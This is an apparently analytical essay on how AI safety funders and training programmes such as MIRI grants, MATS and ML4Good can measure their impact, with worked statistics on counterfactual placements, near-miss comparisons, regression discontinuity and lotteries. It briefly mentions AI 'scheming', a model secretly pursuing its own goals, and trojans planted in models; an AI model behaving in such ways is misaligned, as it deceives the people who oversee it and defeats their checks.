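Replication tests whether a result is true. If an organisation has a method for finding the causes of incidents, another team could try it on 20 incidents with known causes and count how often it finds the right one. This protects against researchers seeing what they expect to see. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a concern from a paper on AI "scheming" (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) that the field could repeat the mistakes of ape language research 50 years ago, because a close-knit group of worried people may read too much into what a model does.

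Adoption by an AI company is stronger evidence that a method is useful than praise is, because the company must spend engineers' time to use the method before releasing a model. But a company may adopt a method because it improves the product, and may later drop it. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, after a surge of interest in the topic. Companies may also use a method without disclosing it. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff scrutinising papers before the company let researchers publish them.

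Citations are easy to count, but they take time to accumulate and partly measure how many people work on a topic. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and rediscover existing methods. A paper that repeats old work can collect citations from people who don't know about that work. An organisation would learn more by counting only the papers in which someone outside its network used its methods, though it would have to read the citing papers to find them.

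### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI safety. MIRI was studying mathematical questions about how a highly reliable AI system would reason, such as how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The work didn't fit any established academic field, so Open Philanthropy found few people who were clearly qualified to assess it.

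MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the first four in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result was still confidential, so MIRI presented it to one adviser and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, and both wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research would make AI safer. The advisers and decision-makers then met for a day to compare impressions.

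With one clear exception, the reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy said its advisers saw the total output as roughly what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It made a grant despite the reviews because it was unsure of its assessment and because MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values long before most people took an interest.

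MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the review was a poor way to distinguish good work from bad. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed by 90% of good work and 95% of bad work, an unfavourable review would lower the estimated probability that the work was good only from 50% to 49%, while a favourable one would raise it to 67%.

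MIRI (2016) accepted most of the criticisms as reasonable, but replied that two of the papers had led directly to logical induction, the more significant result it had kept confidential. It suggested that the earlier papers' importance might have been hard to see from the papers alone.

A year later, a highly regarded machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives this review as the main reason for a grant of $3.75 million over three years, made sooner than planned. Most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research might be extremely valuable. How much one such review should change a funder's estimate depends on how many other reviews there were. With the figures above,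 one favourable review out of ten would raise a 50% estimate only to 55%.

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that renewing its grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) after two years would probably require a stronger case for the research, impressive results from a newer machine learning programme, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". Almost anything could meet the last condition. From 2019, Open Philanthropy also combined the judgements of a committee to set the grant amounts. It gave MIRI $2.65 million over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*) and added $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI (2020) expected this support to cover about 60% of its budget for the next two years.

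MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that MIRI's top priority was now public communication and policy. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time. The advisers' warning about deep learning looks right so far, since all the leading AI models use it. This doesn't show whether logical induction was a good result, and the grants also paid for other work.

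Open Philanthropy asked about relevance and progress separately, and published MIRI's predictions next to its own findings. Other funders could do the same. But the reviewers assessed only MIRI's papers. If they had also read papers by other safety groups, Open Philanthropy could have seen whether the reviewers were unimpressed by MIRI in particular or by the whole field.

### Review without the wait

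Much AI safety research still happens outside universities. An article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that the field has built its own system of training, funding and publishing, in which many researchers and funders are also friends, housemates or partners. It concludes that ideas get too little scrutiny and that the field has given up some of the public trust that academic scientists enjoy.

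The article also describes problems with peer review in computer science. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety research nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Other problems include overworked reviewers who delegate reviews to ChatGPT.

Hobbhahn's objection is a good reason to publish without waiting for a conference, but an organisation can still pay for outside reviews afterwards. Open Philanthropy paid for reviews of work that MIRI had already finished.

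The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research outside the journal system, is trying to make this easier. Its most relevant evaluations so far cover economics, forecasting and a survey of experts on AI safety practices. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation had tracked AI as a priority for more than a year without committing to a clear strategy.

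Independent review can come too late to be useful. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published estimates of how efficiently reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) improves AI models, inferred from charts with redacted axes. Six months later nobody had independently audited his calculations, new results had changed the evidence, and The Unjournal was asking whether an evaluation was still worthwhile. Reviewers are scarce, so a month before finishing a paper, a young organisation would do well to book two.

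### Units and the judgements inside them

A funder choosing between a course and a series of videos needs a common unit, and someone has to decide how many units each result is worth. Two published attempts to do this in AI safety give enough detail for anyone to redo the calculations.

#### Research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, commissioned cost-effectiveness models that use the *quality-adjusted research year*. One unit is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them). Work by other people or on other topics counts for more or less. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the unit to a prize and two conference events, and *Cost-effectiveness of student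 programs for AI safety research* does the same for student programs.

The student post starts with an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would work on adversarial robustness from two years from now until 60 years from now. Without the programme, each would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. The benefit is

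10 × 0.02 × (60 − 2) × (1 − 0) = 11.6 research years

or 58 per $1 million.

This first version treats research in 2080 as equal to research today. The post's later estimates assume that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, because early work on a topic can shape a whole field. Applying the same discount here replaces the 58 years of each career with

(0.8² − 0.8⁶⁰) / (−ln 0.8) ≈ 2.9

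so the programme now produces 2.9 research years per $1 million, a twentieth of the first figure. If half the students would have done equally relevant research anyway, it produces 1.4.

The discount has much less effect on the post's comparisons between student programmes. The post estimates 340 research years per $1 million for undergraduate research stipends, 140 for a student group at a top university, and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high school students. But the student group would rank first at a very high discount rate and tie for last at a very low one.

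Other judgements are harder to spot in the totals. The post counts a professor as ten scientists and a PhD student as a tenth of one. Paying one talented scientist to work for a year on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) counts as 84 research years. The scientist is assumed to be ten times as able as the average, and CAIS considers trojans ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. If the two topics were equally relevant, the figure would be 8.4.

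The post describes most of its assumptions as first-pass guesses. The unit also counts only technical research, so the six-person organisation would score zero for placing 20 excellent investigators with regulators.

#### Viewing time

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) compared makers of AI safety videos in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, named after an organisation that ranks charities by cost-effectiveness. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

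views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience weight is 1 for an average person and might reach a billion for an audience consisting only of the US president. Fidelity measures how well the video conveys an important message, relative to the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 according to how closely the message matches the evaluator's views, so harmful videos can get negative scores. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar.

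The creator of one channel, The Inside View, objected in the comments. Abramovitch had used the views and average length of its TikTok clips to estimate 18 minutes of viewing time per dollar. The creator's own records gave about 160, even with Abramovitch's cost figure. They also disagreed about quality. Abramovitch had given the clips an overall weight of about 0.1, partly because he thought short clips convey a message badly. The creator replied that most of the viewing time came from longer clips. He first proposed a weight of 2, then lowered it to 1 after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok pay much attention.

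| Version | Minutes per dollar | Quality weight | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 18 | 0.1 | 2 |
| With the creator's viewing time | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| With the creator's viewing time and weight | 160 | 1 | 160 |

The same clips can therefore look like a waste of money or as good as the better channels. Better data accounts for a ninefold difference, and the rest is a disagreement about quality that viewing records can't resolve. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of whom he found at two social venues in San Francisco, to name AI safety YouTubers. All of them mentioned Miles first, so he gave Miles's audience a high weight. The creator of The Inside View replied that Miles came to mind because he had been making AI safety videos the longest.

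*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues, more fundamentally, that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Even so, publishing the formula was clearly useful. If Abramovitch and Chen had kept the spreadsheet private, the creator couldn't have corrected the viewing time, and a donor might have relied on the wrong figure.

### When a few people matter most

Results are *heavy-tailed* when a few cases account for most of the total. Suppose that 27 of 30 graduates each do one unit of good and the other three do 60 each. The average is 6.9 units, but no graduate is close to that, and those three graduates produce 87% of the total of 207.

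The average also depends heavily on luck. If each graduate has a 10% chance of being exceptional, a class of 30 will have three exceptional graduates on average. But there is an 18% chance of one or none, and an 18% chance of five or more. A class with one averages 3 units per person, while a class with five averages nearly 11, even if the teaching is equally good.

MATS, a research fellowship, probably has results like this. Ryan Kidd's *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023) lists three alumni who had started teams or organisations, including Apollo Research. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, quotes Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". The grantmaker chose her examples because they were success stories, so they don't show how common such cases are. But a simple count can miss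 how much such cases matter. In her team's 2023 survey, only six of 329 respondents named MATS among the four main influences on their careers, and each counted once, whether they had founded an organisation or taken a junior job.

An organisation that expects a few graduates to produce most of its results should define a large success before the course begins, such as leading an investigation that changes a rule. For each graduate who achieves one, it should write a page on what the course contributed and what the graduate would probably have done without it, then ask an outsider to check the account with the graduate and their employer. It should report the total with and without its three best cases. It can also look back at its admission ratings to see whether it had expected these graduates to do well.

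A programme with no large successes can also use heavy tails as an excuse, because it can always say that its great success is still to come. The organisation can prevent this by stating how common it expects large successes to be. For example, it might claim that 10% of graduates will have one within five years. If that is true, the chance that a class of 30 has none in that time is 4%, and the chance that two such classes have none is only 0.2%. Two classes without a large success would be strong evidence that the claim was wrong.

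### When an indicator may count harm as success

Some graduates of AI safety programmes go on to *capabilities* work, which makes AI systems more powerful and may increase the danger. A commenter from MATS on the grantmaker's post reported that MATS alumni hold about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. Whether that ratio is good depends on how much harm one capabilities researcher does.

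If h is that harm, measured in safety jobs, then 90 alumni in this ratio have a net effect of

80 − 10h

which is positive whenever h is less than 8. Kidd wrote in 2023 that one more typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more capabilities researchers, because most of the latter "do pointless stuff like image generation". That makes h between 0.1 and 0.2 and the net effect about 78 or 79. The MATS commenter now thought that it would take nearer 100 capabilities researchers to cancel out one safety researcher, though 10 wasn't an unreasonable figure. Raising the number from 10 to 100 changes the net effect by less than one job.

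The more serious disagreement is about whether to judge by typical researchers. One participant argued that, loosely speaking, earlier efforts to build the field had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those companies count, such work has probably done more harm than good. Others replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count the wider movement that takes AI risk seriously. Harm can be heavy-tailed too, which a ratio of jobs doesn't capture. If one of the ten capabilities alumni started a company that did enough harm to cancel out the good from 500 safety jobs, the other 89 couldn't make up for it.

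Safety work and capabilities work are also hard to separate. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found three alumni who had selected "working/interning on AI capabilities", but at least one of them described work that included alignment. Another participant in the discussion thought that research which makes today's models behave well might mostly help companies build more powerful ones. If so, some of the 80 safety jobs should be counted as capabilities work.

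The ratio also does not show what the programme changed. If 60 of the 80 would have gone into safety anyway, the programme added 20 safety researchers. If two of the ten would have gone into capabilities anyway, it also added eight capabilities researchers, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. If nine of the ten would have done so, it added only one, a ratio of 20 to 1. Kidd's argument points towards the second case, since the typical scholar was already a graduate student in a technical subject and would probably have worked in AI anyway.

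The six-person organisation has a similar problem with graduates who leave regulators for AI companies. It should record each graduate's employer and the work they do there. It should also decide in advance which jobs count against the course, because staff will find this easier to agree on before they know which graduates hold those jobs. A graduate who helps a company fix the faults she used to investigate might count in the course's favour, but one who helps the company keep its records from investigators should count against the course.

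## Estimating what a training programme changed

Regulators hired four of the 20 engineers in the six-person organisation's first class. Some of the four would probably have joined a regulator without the course, and the organisation's impact depends on how many. Every programme that trains people for AI safety has this problem, and hardly any have published evidence on it.

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, estimates that at least $70 million has gone into AI safety talent programmes. In her 2026 audit of 17 of them, she looked for basic information on how each had measured its results.

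| What the programme has published or done | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison with people who did not take part | 0 |
| Fixed its outcome measures before a class began | 0 |
| Published a full cost per outcome, including staff time | 1 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Published caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

BlueDot Impact states that 25% of its graduates get impactful roles within six months. Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role and no indication of how many graduates the figure covers.

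The audit covers only what programmes have made public. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without releasing the results. Those studies may be good, but a new organisation can't copy their methods or compare its own results with theirs.

### Two questions about every placement

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got the job without the programme and nobody equally good would have filled it.

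Suppose regulators hire six graduates from the second class. Two of them would have joined a regulator without the course. For three of the other four jobs, the regulator had an equally good runner-up. The course has then given regulators one investigator they would otherwise have lacked, though its organisers could truthfully report six placements in a grant report.

The test is slightly too strict because it leaves out what the runners-up do next. If one of them takes a different safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field has still gained a person. To count such cases, an evaluator would have to track the runners-up too.

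Most evaluation methods address only the first question. Answering the second requires evidence from employers, no matter how well a programme has compared its participants with other people.

### Asking participants

The cheapest method is to ask participants what they would have done otherwise. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Asked about speed, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

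A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, so some 85 didn't reply. Of those who did, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. It is presumably well inside that range, but the survey can't narrow it further. MATS said it was separately looking up where every alumnus had ended up, which is a better way to measure the share.

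The 78% is also hard to interpret because it combines people who answered "possibly" with people who answered "probably". If "possibly" means a 25% chance and "probably" a 75% chance, the figure could represent anywhere from 20% to 59% of the publications, depending on how many people chose each answer. The most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, which takes less work than a conference paper.

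Even a perfect response rate wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that people have to guess what they would have done without the programme. Thomas-Walters notes that, in the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She suggests that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people. That is plausible, but some may have been willing to work unpaid because they thought the programme would give them opportunities they couldn't get on their own.

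Kidd replied that the best applicants would presumably go straight to a full-time safety job if they could get one. This is some evidence that they couldn't get such a job at the time. It doesn't show whether they would have found one six months later.

MATS (2026) also describes a later survey, which 123 alumni answered in 2025. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. Some figures are hard to take literally, such as 94% of the 18 respondents from the most recent class working at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies. The paper also concludes that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials. This holds when the answers are added together, since a stronger CV, connections and mentors' references got 75 mentions in total. Improved skills got 32, but were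 the most common single answer.

A programme can improve such surveys at little expense. ML4Good (2026) runs free eight-day residential bootcamps for people who want to work on AI risk. Thomas-Walters's audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had already used in a funding application. The assessment gives a response rate, an estimate for alumni who didn't reply, a full cost per outcome and caveats. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to add one for its next class.

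An outsider can also estimate what participants would have done without the programme. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp. Its evaluators looked up the careers of 101 participants, identified those who did more safety research after the camp, and judged whether each would have done so anyway. This method covers people who ignore surveys, and an outsider has less reason to overstate the programme's effect. But according to the assessment, the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so some who seemed to become researchers because of the camp may have done so without it.

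### Asking people already in the field

Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey asked people already in the field what had brought them there. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% of the 329 respondents named a programme or organisation funded by Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team among the four main influences on their careers. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, at 20%. Respondents chose their own answers, which could include a partner or their own curiosity, without being steered towards the funded programmes.

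But the survey covered people who were already working on catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. It left out those who went through the same programmes and then did something else. Suppose, to simplify, that everyone who attended a funded programme names it, so that 60% of those who stayed had attended one. If 60% of those who left had attended one too, the programmes had no visible effect on who stayed. If only 30% of the leavers had, the odds of staying were

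(0.6 / 0.4) / (0.3 / 0.7) = 3.5

times as high for people who had attended as for people who hadn't. Medical researchers call this a *case-control study*. Coefficient Giving could run one by surveying people who showed an early interest in AI safety and then dropped out. Even then, some of the difference would arise because keener people are more likely both to attend and to stay.

### Asking employers

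Thomas-Walters found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that came close to answering the second question. It reported that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

She suggests asking hiring managers, at the time of the hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. Managers will remember the runner-up much better that week than a year later. Employers' records can help too. If a vacancy stayed open for eight months and the employer advertised it three times, a graduate who filled it probably didn't displace anyone as good.

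Evidence on whether safety jobs would be filled anyway is mixed. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them, so organisations mostly hire people who need little supervision. MATS mainly trains people early in their careers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the surplus of junior researchers. But *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* describes key institutions competing ruthlessly for a small pool of people, and employers regularly asking its author for names.

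Both accounts could be right, because there may be many people who could do a junior job under supervision and few who could work alone in their first month. Graduates who need supervision will mostly displace similar applicants, while those who can work alone will fill jobs that might otherwise have stayed open.

Employers in the MATS Research interviews also used fellowships to learn about candidates, because a mentor who has worked with someone for months knows much more about them than an interviewer can learn. This saves employers time even when they would eventually have hired the same person. A programme could ask hiring managers roughly how much time they would otherwise have spent on the search, and report that saving separately from the number of people it added to the field.

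MATS Research did fewer interviews about government and policy jobs, but the main gap it found there was a shortage of people with both policy knowledge and experience inside government. The six-person organisation could therefore ask whether its graduates beat the runner-up because they were better engineers or because they understood how a regulator works. If understanding regulators made the difference, a two-week course for engineers whom regulators already want to hire might do as much good as four months of training.

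### Comparing participants with near misses

A *near-miss applicant* is someone who scored just below a programme's admission cutoff and was rejected. Most AI safety programmes score applications, keep applicants' contact details and reject far more people than they admit, so they could already compare near-miss applicants with participants.

Impact Academy did this for Future Academy, a six-month programme for students and people early in their careers. It admitted 21 fellows and offered the 30 best rejected applicants a $20 gift card to answer a survey, and 14 of them answered.

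Of Future Academy's fellows, 92% said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good, but so did 71% of the rejected applicants. Without that comparison, the 92% would have looked like an excellent result. The difference is 21 percentage points. If about 18 fellows answered this question, as they did when asked how satisfied they were, the margin of error is about 27 points either way, so the programme may have changed many careers or none.

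Impact Academy also rated how much good each person's career seemed likely to do. For each fellow, it then calculated

(rating after − rating before) × share of the change due to the programme

so a fellow who rose from 2 to 10, with 10% of the change due to Future Academy, counted as 0.8. The total was 22.8, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per point, and about four fellows produced most of it. Impact Academy based the programme's share on its own judgement and the fellows' answers.

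The rejected applicants served as a separate check, and their final ratings were 40% lower than the fellows'. The programme may not explain the whole gap. Impact Academy had chosen the fellows because they looked more promising, so they probably started ahead. Staff also knew the fellows well by then and knew the rejected applicants only from a survey. It would be fairer to compare how much each group's ratings changed, using a rater who didn't know who had attended.

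#### Lessons from research grants

Researchers have made many more of these comparisons for grants to young scientists. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian medical researchers who won a grant did not increase their publications or citations more than rejected applicants did. Young scientists tend to publish more as their careers advance, so comparing only the winners' output before and after the grant would have made it look effective.

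The choice of whom to leave out also matters. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 winners of grants from Britain's Medical Research Council with 406 applicants who were rejected at the final stage. They gave extra weight to people who resembled the other group in age, earlier funding and other recorded characteristics. The winners later raised more research money, but overall they did not publish significantly more or get more citations, although women who won got more citations than women who were rejected.

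Stavropoulou and Viney had first removed 45 unsuccessful applicants who won an early-career award elsewhere. That makes sense for comparing people who had an award with people who had none. But an AI safety programme estimating what it changed should keep rejected applicants who got into another fellowship, because some of its own participants would have done the same without it. Removing them would take some of the strongest people out of the comparison group and make the programme look more effective than it was.

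Rejection can also change the people who receive it. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed 561 scientists who narrowly won a large grant from the US National Institutes of Health and 623 who narrowly missed one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's system by about 12.6 percentage points over ten years. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the papers near-miss applicants published in the first five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, against 13.3% for the winners.

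Someone who compared only the scientists who stayed might conclude that winning hurt them, while someone who counted how many stayed would conclude that it helped. A training programme can avoid part of this confusion by choosing an outcome it can record for everyone, such as whether each person works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.

Discouragement among rejected applicants can still inflate the estimate of a programme's effect. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes another funding competition, in which narrow winners later received more than twice as much money as narrow losers, partly because the losers stopped competing. Suppose 30% of applicants would have found a safety job if the programme had never existed, but rejection discourages some, so only 25% of rejected applicants find one, compared with 40% of participants. Comparing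 the two groups would give an effect of 15 percentage points, although the programme raised participants' chances by only 10.

### How many people a comparison needs

The formula that called for 1.4 million parallel histories gives a more manageable answer here. To tell a programme that places 40% of people from a comparison group in which 25% find similar jobs, an evaluator needs

7.85 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.15² ≈ 149

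or about 150 people in each group for the same 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Smaller groups can detect only larger effects.

| People in each group | Smallest gap they can reliably detect, if 25% of the comparison group succeed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 40 points |
| 30 | 34 points |
| 60 | 24 points |
| 150 | 15 points |
| 600 | 7 points |

Comparing a class of 30 with 30 applicants who narrowly missed a place could reliably detect a rise in the placement rate from 25% to 59%, an increase very few programmes could hope to achieve. If the programme raised the rate to 40%, the comparison would find a statistically significant difference only about 24% of the time. A funder who took "no significant difference" to mean "no effect" would wrongly dismiss the programme the other 76% of the time. Reporting the gap in placement rates with its margin of error is better because it shows readers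 which effects remain possible.

The organisation should also count everyone it admitted, including those who dropped out. Regulators hired four of the first 20 students admitted by the six-person organisation, or 20%. Counting only the 17 who finished would give 24%, but it would make the comparison with the near misses unfair, because some of them would also have dropped out and nobody can tell which.

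### Regression discontinuity

Participants score higher in selection than applicants who narrowly missed admission, so they might do somewhat better even if the programme taught them nothing. *Regression discontinuity* separates the programme's effect from this difference by looking for a jump in outcomes at the admission cutoff, where ability presumably changes only gradually.

Suppose a programme admits applicants who score 70 or more out of 100. Eighteen months later, the evaluator finds out who works full-time on AI safety. Each band below contains the same number of people.

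| Score | Decision | Working full-time on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 | Rejected | 15% |
| 60–70 | Rejected | 25% |
| 70–80 | Admitted | 47% |
| 80–90 | Admitted | 57% |

The success rate is 52% among admitted applicants and 20% among rejected applicants, a gap of 32 percentage points. Comparing only the score bands just above and just below the admission cutoff reduces the gap to 22 percentage points. But success rises by about one percentage point for each point of score on both sides of the cutoff, so part of the remaining gap reflects differences between the applicants.

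The evaluator fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to those admitted, and extends both to a score of 70. The first line reaches 30% there and the second 42%. The difference of 12 percentage points is the estimated effect of admission on an applicant who scores 70.

Some people who are admitted don't attend, and some who are initially rejected get in later from a waiting list. If 90% of applicants just above the line attend, and 10% of those just below it do, crossing the line raises attendance by 80 percentage points. The estimated effect of attending is then the 12-point effect of crossing the line divided by 0.8, or 15 points.

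The evaluator should also check whether staff raised the scores of applicants they favoured to get them over the line. An unusual number of scores of 70 and 71, with few at 69, would suggest they did. Age, qualifications and previous experience should change smoothly across the line. Wang and colleagues, who used regression discontinuity as one of their methods, compared 11 such characteristics and found no significant differences between applicants who narrowly succeeded and those who narrowly missed out.

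The method needs more people than a simple comparison, because the end of a fitted line is less certain than an average. If applicants are spread evenly over the scores and the evaluator fits a separate straight line on each side of the cutoff, each line's estimate at the cutoff has four times the variance of an average of the same people. Detecting a 15-point gap would take about 600 people on each side instead of 150.

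A small programme may therefore do better to compare the applicants it narrowly rejected with those it narrowly accepted, and accept a little bias. Thomas-Walters gives some reason to think the bias would be small. She cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The ratings typically changed by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and the two researchers who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If scores are that noisy, a half-point difference between two applicants means very little.

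The evaluator also has to find the cutoff that determines who gets in. In 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS, and roughly the top 600 by a composite score went on to the final stage. Mentors then ranked their own applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers. If someone just inside the 600 had a 5% chance of an offer, a programme that raised participants' prospects by 15 percentage points would produce a jump of only 0.75 points at the 600 cutoff. It is more useful to compare the last person each mentor took with the first person on that mentor's waiting list.

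### Admission by lottery

Choosing participants by lottery from the qualified applicants makes those admitted and those turned away alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. Comparing the two groups also doesn't require fitting lines to the data.

*Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two randomised trials by a small charity, Animal Advocacy Careers. One tested one-to-one careers calls and the other an online course, both for people who wanted to help animals. The charity registered its plans publicly, invited 68 of 134 applicants to a call and 161 of 321 to the course, all chosen at random, and sent the others an apology.

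Six months after they applied, the invited applicants reported more promising changes on several measures. But many people didn't answer the follow-up survey, especially in the control groups, so the remaining groups were no longer properly random. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers still sees tentative evidence that both services helped, which seems reasonable if the evidence is treated as no more than tentative.

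The charity also looked up the roles applicants listed on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, and found the results promising. The LinkedIn data didn't depend on who answered a survey or on whether people wanted to please the charity, but it was too soon for many career plans to have succeeded.

The course trial had enough people to detect a gap of about 15 percentage points in a simple placement rate, but only 42 of the 161 people invited finished the course. If only finishing helped, the course would have had to raise the finishers' placement rate by nearly 60 points to produce a 15-point gap among everyone invited. A trial is easier to interpret when most of the people invited finish the course.

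#### Whether a class is too precious to randomise

Kidd's objections to a lottery at MATS, that time is short and that mentors choose their own fellows, are strongest if every place is filled by lot. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4 with later performance, filling all 120 places by lot from the 240 highest-scoring of 2,200 applicants would lower the class's average performance by about an eighth of a standard deviation. It would also exclude half of the very best applicants, which could be a serious loss if a few people produce most of the results.

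A lottery for only the last places would lower the class average much less. If MATS admitted the top 80 applicants as usual and drew lots among the next 80 for the other 40 places, the average would fall by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Four such classes would provide 160 people who won a place in the lottery and 160 who did not, enough to detect a 15-point gap between the two groups.

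Mentors could also still choose their fellows. If half of MATS's roughly 100 mentors each had one place left and two candidates they couldn't choose between, they could decide by coin toss. One class would then produce 50 matched pairs, each with one candidate who got the place and one who didn't.

Fairness is a harder objection. In the discussion under the audit, one participant called a lottery for a flagship programme ethically "a bit savage", because it could deny someone a place at a critical point in their career. Another replied that the ranking of good applicants is mostly noise, and suggested announcing the rules in advance and giving those who lost the draw a certificate that they had qualified. The certificate would help them with employers and so shrink the gap between the groups. That may be useful, because the remaining gap would be a better measure of what the training and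 connections added, apart from the prestige of admission.

Kidd also doubted that the result would be worth the wait. As with a pilot, that depends on whether the result could change whom the programme admits, what it teaches or whether it continues.

#### When participants take jobs from the comparison group

Even when a lottery decides who gets a place, comparing participants with those who lost the draw can overstate the programme's effect on the field if both groups compete for the same jobs. Suppose that 30 participants and 30 people who lost the draw apply for 18 jobs, all of which will be filled. Without the programme, each group would get nine jobs. With it, participants get 13 (43%) and the others get five (17%), a gap of 27 percentage points, but the total number of people hired is still 18.

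The participants may be better at those jobs, which would be a benefit, but placement rates don't measure that. The risk is greatest where jobs are few and specialised, such as at AI regulators. The six-person organisation would still need to call hiring managers even if it had admitted every student at random.

### Pooling classes and programmes

Most programmes would need years to collect 150 participants, and by then they might have changed substantially. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes combining data across programmes. Five programmes with classes of 30 could reach 150 in a single round if each also supplied data on 30 applicants who narrowly missed admission. They would have to agree on one outcome and one date for checking it, and record each applicant's score as its distance from that programme's admission cutoff.

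A pooled average can't show which programmes work. A gap of 15 points across five programmes could mean that each raises the placement rate by 15 points, or that one raises it by 55 and the others by five. The average would help a funder a good deal in deciding how much to spend on training in general, but little in deciding whether to renew a grant to one of the programmes.

The programmes also share applicants. An applicant rejected by one programme may get into another, and would then be a near miss for the first and a participant in the second. If 20% of near misses attend a programme that is just as good, their placement rate rises from 25% to 28% and the gap with participants shrinks from 15 points to 12, so the number of people needed in each group rises from about 150 to 240.

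The evaluator could treat this smaller gap as the effect of adding one more programme to a field that already has several. To estimate the effect of having any programme at all, she would have to identify who attended another programme and adjust for that, which requires a list of participants shared between programmes. Kairos is building a database that could help, though it will include only people who agree to be in it.

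### What happens to the best participants

Comparing near misses with people who narrowly got in shows how a programme affected people it almost rejected, but founders often care most about the people it would never have rejected. In the same discussion, someone who had worked with ML4Good wrote that in a class of 15, the top three often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th doesn't measure the programme's effect on those three.

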